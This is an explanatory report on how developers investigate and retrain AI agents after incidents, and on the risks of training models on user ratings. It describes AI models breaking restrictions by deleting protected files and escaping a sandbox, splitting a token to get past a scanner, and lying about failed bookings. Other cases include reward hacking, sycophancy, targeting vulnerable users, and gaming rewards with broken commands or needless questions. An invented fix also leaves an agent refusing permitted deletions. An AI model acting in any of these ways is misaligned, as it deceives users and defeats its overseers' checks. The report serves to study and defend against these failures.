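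Developers can also roll back a model that is still in training. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic resumed from a version saved before these habits appeared, and changed the training tasks because they would probably have taught the model the same habits again.

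### From one report to new training

Retraining starts with reproducing the failure. The developer of the publisher's agent gives it the editor's job 200 times on a copy of the drive, and it deletes protected files in 24 runs, or 12%. The developer then changes one condition at a time. The rate falls to 1% when the job takes under ten minutes, and also when deleting the temporary files frees enough space. The agent therefore tends to break the restriction late in a long job, when obeying it would mean leaving the job unfinished.

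The developer can now search the logs for similar failures. A search for deletions in protected folders would find only cases like the editor's. A better search would look for any explicit restriction that the agent broke to finish a job, such as sending an email that the user had told it to leave as a draft. If the developer finds 40 wrongful deletions and 160 other broken restrictions, four fifths of the cases don't involve deleting files.

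The next step is to build an *incident-derived evaluation*, a test that recreates a real failure to check whether a model still fails that way. The test for the publisher's agent needs a drive full of invented documents, an instruction to keep some of them, and a reason for the agent to break it. The developer should score the test by checking which files remain, because the agent's summary may be false. Some of the test jobs should require deletions, or an agent that deleted nothing would get a perfect score. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) adds that tests should match the length of real jobs, which matters here because the agent rarely fails in short ones.

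The developer then changes the training. If the agent earned points for every gigabyte it freed, no matter which files it deleted, the training rewarded the behaviour the editor complained about. Correcting how points are awarded would help more than adding examples of obedience.

Defects in training tasks are common. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems including broken tasks and *reward hacking*, in which a model earns the reward without doing the work. It also found that human reviewers had dismissed some of its automatic warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

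Training a model on flawed tasks can affect its behaviour far beyond those tasks. In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as severe. A developer that finds one kind of misbehaviour should look for the training that rewarded it, since that training may have encouraged other kinds too.

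### A narrow fix that passes its test

Finally, the developer tests the retrained agent on cases it held back from training. The result depends on how different those cases are.

Suppose the developer writes 600 versions of the editor's job with different folder names, trains the agent on 500 of them and tests it on the other 100. The agent deletes no protected files in the tests. But the test versions are so similar to the training versions that the agent could pass by learning not to delete from a folder the user has just named.

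A wider fix would train the agent on many kinds of restriction and stop rewarding work that breaks any of them. The developer would use tasks involving email only for testing. These invented results compare the two fixes.

| Share of runs in which the agent goes wrong | Before | After the narrow fix | After the wider fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| It deletes files it should keep | 12% | 0% | 1% |
| It replaces those files with empty ones | 8% | 9% | 1% |
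| It sends an email it should leave as a draft | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| It refuses to delete temporary files | 1% | 14% | 2% |

The narrow fix does slightly better on the test built from the editor's report, so a developer that looked only at that test would choose it. But with the narrow fix, the agent still breaks restrictions in other ways and has become less useful. The email results are the best evidence for the wider fix. None of the training involved email, so the fall from 10% to 2% suggests that the agent's general habit of breaking restrictions has weakened.

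Even 100 runs without a failure can easily miss a rare fault. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 30,000 such runs. It can reduce the work by starting each run at the point where the agent might misbehave, with the drive nearly full and the temporary files already gone, but it would then learn less about how often that situation arises.

### OpenAI pauses an internal model

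OpenAI went through most of these steps with a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways OpenAI's existing tests had missed.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then submitted its work on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and six later record-setting entries cited it, which no repair to the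 model could undo.

In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an access token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces, rejoined them only when the program ran, and told the user it was doing this to get around the scanner. Checking each action separately can miss a plan carried out over several actions.

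OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long jobs, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user reviews it. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use.

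Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of its misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process on the machine that the model was allowed to stop, which failed only because it timed out. If OpenAI rated this near miss by its outcome, the rating was too low. By 20 July, several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

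Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing such a candid account, but objected that the company had returned a severely misaligned model to use. He thought the repairs mostly catch the model's attempts to get around restrictions and do little to remove its motivation to try. He also doubted that forgetting was the real problem, writing that "goals are trumping instructions".

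The scanner case supports him, because the model explained that it was evading the scanner, so better memory would not have stopped it. For less obvious cases, a developer could copy a session just before the violation and ask the copy which restrictions apply. If the copy can state the rule that the original then breaks, the model hasn't forgotten it.

OpenAI partly answers the criticism by describing training meant to reduce the model's tendency to take unwanted actions. But the published replay results show how much the safeguards caught, not how often the model still attempted such actions. The comments Mowshowitz quotes from two OpenAI employees don't address whether the tendency remains. Dean Ball called for careful measurement, monitoring and transparency, and a colleague who posts as roon thought it was a good sign that the company had taken down a popular system.

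The difference could matter more with later models. Suppose one developer's model makes 100 attempts to evade a restriction and a monitor catches 95% of them, while another's makes 20 attempts and a weaker monitor catches 60%. The developer with the better monitor has fewer successful attempts, five compared with eight. If more capable successors try just as often but both monitors catch only half of the attempts, 50 succeed at the first developer and ten at the second.

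The break-in at Hugging Face happened in a training and testing environment, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI's new monitor failed in ordinary internal use.

### Anthropic rebuilds its incidents

Anthropic searched its records for its own break-ins and turned them into tests. In one test, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information, but because of a misconfiguration, it can only do so by going outside the systems it may attack. In others, the model can't finish without probing its sandbox or breaking out of it. Anthropic based another test on part of the Hugging Face attack.

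In the misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, according to Anthropic.

We can't tell from these scores whether the newer models would have stopped on the real internet. They took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the test. But Mythos 5 had written the same thing during the real incident, when it was wrong. It would help to run the exercise in several versions, with progressively stronger signs that the systems are real. A model that responds to this evidence should attack less often as the signs get stronger.

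Mythos 5 tended to explain away such signs, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. Anthropic could not find a single root cause, but it found that adding training tasks aimed at alignment reduced this tendency on an evaluation held back from training. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates on that evaluation. This is better evidence of a real fix than the fall from 80% to 30%, because it comes from a broader test and links the improvement to a particular change in training.

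Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Its pre-release tests now include such an exercise. Anthropic expects that other gaps remain in its tests, and the next incident may well involve one of them.

### The school buses of Austin

A test can show that a repair works in the situations the developer thought to include. In Austin, Texas, people outside Waymo checked on the road whether a repair to its taxis worked. The taxis are a different kind of AI system from an agent that tidies files on a drive, but they too act without anyone approving each step.

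Texas drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arms are out. From August 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. The bus drivers reported none of these violations, according to the Austin school district's assistant police chief in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district found them in footage from its bus cameras, which it reviewed only after a similar incident in Atlanta. A bus driver with children crossing the road has more urgent things to do than identify passing cars, so a count based on drivers' reports would have missed nearly all the violations.

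Waymo explained the cause in its recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The new software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would then drive on. Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case, from 22 September, and its engineers traced the fault in October. They installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

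The district therefore mattered more for checking the repair than for finding the fault. On 5 November, Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated 20 November, listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after that assurance. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road.

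The district demanded the fastest fix available, which was to keep the cars off the road for about four hours each morning and afternoon while buses were running. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused. When announcing the recall in December, Waymo said it believed the software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

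Some of the cars involved in the five late violations may not have received the fix yet, so those violations don't prove that it was faulty. But the original fault can't explain all the district's citations. Waymo linked 12 to it, the last on 14 November. CBS News reported that the district had issued 20 by 1 December, so there were at least eight that Waymo had not traced to this fault.

An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin. The car then prompted a remote human assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Even if the November fix had worked perfectly, it would not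 have prevented this, because the assistant, not the software, made the mistake.

| Period | Who counted | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| August to 1 December 2025 | The school district | 20 |
| 2 December 2025 to early March 2026 | The school district | 5 |
| March to early November 2026 | Waymo | None |

The Texas Tribune (2026) reports the district's later total of 25. The count fell from 20 in the autumn to five in the next 14 weeks, some of which were school holidays. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that there were no citations after March.

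If the winter rate had continued through the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, the district would have issued about seven more citations. The chance of it issuing none would have been about one in 1,000. So if the district kept checking its video in the same way, the cars' behaviour probably improved after March, and the November update alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

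On 6 November 2026 the regulator opened an investigation covering 2,895 cars into whether the recall had worked (International Business Times, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*, 2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents took place after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Most of the Austin citations came before then, so the regulator must be looking at a different set of incidents.

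Neither count adjusts for how often the cars met a stopped school bus. Waymo's logs should contain the number of encounters, and the district's video provides a count of violations independent of the company. With both, the regulator could compare the rate of violations before the update, after it and since March.

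## What happens when models are trained on users' ratings

Waymo's engineers traced the school-bus fault before they changed the cars' software. The developer of a language model can train it directly on users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or an irritated reply, without first tracing the fault. Supporters point out that users react to real work, and to far more answers than anyone could investigate. Critics expect the model to learn to please the people who rate it. This is a serious worry with agents that report on their own work, because a false report can please people too.

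### From a thumbs-up to a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, software gives each one a score called a *reward*, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Since users rate few answers, the developer usually trains a second model, called the *reward model*, to predict how likely a user is to approve of an answer. The reward model can then score any answer, including ones no user has seen.

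Developers usually combine several rewards, in the simplest case as a weighted sum:

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Each *r* is an answer's score for one quality, such as accuracy, safety or predicted approval, and each *w* is the weight the developer gives that quality.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot partly on the heart emojis that users attach to about one message in 1,000. They scored helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts on separate sets of prompts, and weighted how much each counted in training. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight for hearts differed across three versions of the model. They then tested the three versions with live users.

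| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished. This reward hacking came from ordinary users' sincere reactions. The gain in hearts also looks too small to justify the loss in helpfulness. Hearts are so rare that 28% more of them means about 28 extra per 100,000 messages, while the helpfulness score fell by 16%. Han and colleagues thought the middle version struck a better balance.

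### When a false report earns more

In an invented example, an agent tries to book a flight and fails. If it honestly says "I failed", 30% of users like the answer. If it falsely says "done", 70% of the users who don't check like it, and so do 5% of those who do. When a share *c* of users check, the false report's approval rate is:

0.70 × (1 − *c*) + 0.05 × *c* = 0.70 − 0.65*c*

The false report's rating is higher than the honest report's 0.30 whenever *c* is below 0.40 / 0.65, or about 0.62. Training on these ratings therefore favours the false report unless more than about 62% of users check. That rate would be hard to reach, since people fixed only about half of the hidden faults even in the second round of the Python experiment.

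The 62% threshold applies to the people who rate, who may differ from users as a whole. If 70% of users check but are half as likely to rate as those who don't, they make up only 54% of raters, which is below the threshold, so the false report wins.

Adding a second reward can change whether an honest or a false report earns more. Suppose only 20% of users check, so 57% like the false report. The developer adds an accuracy reward from software that catches one false report in five. An honest report always gets 1 for accuracy, and a false one gets 0.8 on average. If the rating has weight *w* and accuracy has weight 1 − *w*, the honest report earns more only when *w* is below about 0.43. If the developer raised *w* from 0.4 to 0.5, the false report would earn more, and the first visible effect might be that users are happier.

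### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT was a chatbot rather than an agent, but developers can use ratings to train both in the same way.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

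OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither of its two accounts describes training the same model without the ratings to see whether the flattery disappeared. The first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives a simpler explanation, that OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback. The ratings probably contributed to the flattery, but it is unclear how much.

Users' reactions also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and users' reactions, and released it.

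The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that users complained the model had become fawning. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up.

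Users' ratings helped to cause the model's flattery, and their complaints helped to expose it. A thumbs-up records only that a user liked one answer, and people often like compliments. Users need several conversations, or a comparison with other people's, to notice that the model praises every idea. They can then describe that pattern in a complaint, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't let them do.

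OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when trials with users look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but did not promise to stop training on ratings.

### Learning whom to deceive

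Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in simulations how much worse the problem could become (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They repeatedly trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models acting as users.

One of the models handled bookings with a tool that returned an error the customer couldn't see. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the customer out of the trip. Another held therapy-like conversations with simulated users. Most of these users approved of sensible advice, but 2% approved when the model encouraged something harmful, such as drug use. The model learned to identify the 2% from the information it had about them and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while behaving properly with the rest.

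Training can produce different behaviour for different users, so the sensible majority won't necessarily outvote the 2%. In the flight example, suppose that 80% of users check and the agent can tell who they are. Honesty with everyone gets 30% approval, and lying to everyone gets 18%. Lying only to those who don't check gets 0.20 × 70% + 0.80 × 30%, or 38%. The 62% threshold therefore gives no protection against an agent that can tell its users apart, since selective lying gets more approval than honesty as long as anyone fails to check.

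The obvious remedies often worked poorly. Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking model then stopped lying about success but learned to discourage customers from booking, which is harder to detect. Mixing in standard safety examples did little to reduce harmful encouragement, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. It also improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was.

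These were simulations, and the researchers deliberately described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent, though they report that the result didn't rely on telling the model this. The booking result is more worrying because it can occur with users who aren't gullible, as long as they can't see an error message.

Later studies of live products have confirmed that models game real users' reactions, but they don't report checking for this kind of targeting. In Han and colleagues' trial, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Lonely people may just have enjoyed a warmer chatbot, but a developer should look for targeting in those conversations first, rather than average over all users.

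*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) is the closest later test of the booking problem. Two small models worked as customer-service agents for 30 simulated days, and each night they trained on conversations the customers seemed to have approved of. The customers, played by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, couldn't see the database that recorded whether the agent had done the job, so they often thanked it for work it hadn't done. Only 20% of the conversations used for training were successes. The larger model completed 23% of test tasks at the start and 4% at the end.

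False thanks explain only part of that fall. The same model's score also fell, to 13%, when it trained only on real successes. Most of those successes involved airline tasks, so the training may have narrowed its skills. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be chance. The difference is much clearer on airline tasks, where the model trained on real successes finished at 35% and the one trained on customers' thanks at 2%.

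Kongsilp also ran a simulated shop in which customers knew whether they had got the right product. Three of five models collapsed after one night because the software used to interpret customers' reactions mistook polite resignation, such as "thank you so much for trying", for approval. For two weeks, stricter software kept four of five models close to those trained on true outcomes, but they too had declined badly by day 60. The stricter software had accepted only about two conversations a day, though Kongsilp doesn't know whether that caused the decline.

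### Corrections in ordinary conversation

A user who writes "I said size 9" tells the developer much more than one who clicks thumbs-down. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that such follow-ups are common. In a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, users asked again with some feedback or clarification in 26.5% of their messages and expressed praise or satisfaction in 1.25%.

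Jin and colleagues had a model use users' corrections to rewrite its unsatisfactory answers, then trained it to prefer the rewrites to the originals. When they used every rewrite, the model gained 2.5 points on a test based on real users' requests. When they used only the rewrites that another model rated highly, it gained 23.4 points. An AI judge scored this test, but ten people who compared answers also preferred the trained model's about 73% of the time. Raw corrections were evidently too noisy to help much, since users change their minds, ask for harmful things or are wrong.

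The method also helped with reasoning. Simulated users pointed out which step of a maths solution was wrong, without saying how to fix it, and average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. This is encouraging for reports from frontline staff, who can often see that something is wrong without knowing why.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a rewrite. They ask how likely the model would have been to choose each word of its answer if it had already seen the user's next message. The training signal for a word is:

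log (probability after seeing the message / probability before)

If a user complains "I said YES or NO only", the explanatory words after "YES" become less likely given that complaint, so they get a negative signal and training discourages them. If the user's next message is about something else, the signal is close to zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model on 14,000 real conversations selected because they contained feedback. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on a general test of answers, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. With 14,000 conversations picked at random, the gains were about half as large, and the model's score on hard maths and coding questions fell slightly. They warn that the method can't distinguish a well-meant correction from an attempt to train the model to misbehave.

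Corrections are a better training signal than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but they depend just as much on what the user can see. A traveller who wrongly believes the agent has booked their flight won't correct it, and will instead say thank you or ask about hotels. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, a change of subject sometimes counted slightly in the answer's favour.

### Products that retrain on live use

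Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, has gone furthest in shortening the path from users' reactions to model training. It first trained on users' reactions with its code-completion model, which handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Users accept or reject each suggestion, so Cursor gets feedback without asking for it.

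Cursor then applied a similar approach to Composer, its coding agent, and can release a newly trained version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that in a live trial the agent's edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.1%. These gains are small, but a company that retrains several times a day could accumulate many of them.

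Composer also found two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding sessions in which the agent sent a broken command to a tool. Composer learned to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so that the failures never counted. Cursor fixed this by scoring broken commands as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward.

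Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder in live use than in a simulated test, because real users want their work done and will object. Each attempt then helps developers find a flaw in the reward. This argument is persuasive for code that fails when the user runs it, but users won't object to a false claim that nobody checks. Rapid retraining makes such claims harder to deal with. If a fault takes two weeks to be discovered, Cursor could have released 67 newer versions by then, each trained on ratings from people who didn't know about the fault.

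Meta was more cautious with the AI characters it offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the model. Seven of the eight released after the public launch increased how much people used the characters. The exception was version 12. The reward model scored its answers above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, but in only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing. Real users spent slightly less time or effort on it, and it overused emojis. Meta now treats a rate above 65% as a warning that the model has learned to get high scores from the reward model instead of satisfying people.

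Nie and colleagues used paid annotators' judgements as the main reward because users' own signals were noisy. They used predicted thumbs-up reactions only to help choose training examples. Their goal was still engagement, which a model can fully achieve without being honest, and people may well spend longer with a character that flatters them.

### Tests, checks and delays

One remedy is to use ratings to judge finished models but not to train them. Han and colleagues' reward model predicted real hearts with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the chatbot that hadn't been trained on hearts. Choosing among ten versions leaves little opportunity to exploit the score, whereas their training ran for about 10,000 steps of 128 examples each.

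The GPT-4o update passed a trial with users, so user approval isn't a sufficient test. A test that recreates the hidden booking error would be better, because it checks whether the agent admits the failure. The test wouldn't correct the agent, but it would stop the developer from releasing a version that had learned to lie in that situation.

Developers can also check users' reactions before training on them. *ToolRLA* (2026) describes an agent for advisers. Each week, its developers collect 200 to 300 suspicious sessions, such as those where a tool failed or the adviser asked again within 30 seconds. Every two or three weeks, they train the agent on only the verified failures. The share of tasks completed rose from 88% to 91% in three months, but without a comparison group it's hard to know how much of the rise came from training on these failures.

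Checking every session would be too expensive for most companies, but checking a random sample can be enough if the penalty is large. For example, the flight agent's developer could compare one session in ten with the airline's records and, whenever it finds a false "done", replace the user's rating with a penalty worth four likes. The developer could instead ask for ratings later, when more users have discovered that the "done" was false. If 20% of users check at once and half of those still unaware find out each week, 60% know after one week, which is just too few, and 80% after two.

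| Source of the reward | Honest "I failed" | False "done", all users | False "done", users who still don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating given at once | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Rating given at once, with one session in ten checked | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Rating given after two weeks | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.70 |

Both remedies make honesty more rewarding on average. But if the agent can recognise users who won't discover a lie, only the random checks remove its incentive to lie to them. The checks must also cover evasions, or the agent may learn to discourage people from booking, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

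Random checks need a record that the agent can't alter, such as an airline's bookings. Advice on whether to change jobs has no such record, so a delayed rating may be the best measure available. There is still little evidence that delaying ratings helps. Cursor has taken a step towards delayed feedback by measuring whether an edit stays in the code, and it plans to learn from longer tasks that users judge as a whole. Kongsilp proposes learning from later events, such as a returned product or a cancelled booking, but hasn't tested this. Fewer people will answer after two weeks, and for some tasks even that is too early, since a traveller may discover a missing flight only at the airport, three months after thanking the agent for booking it.
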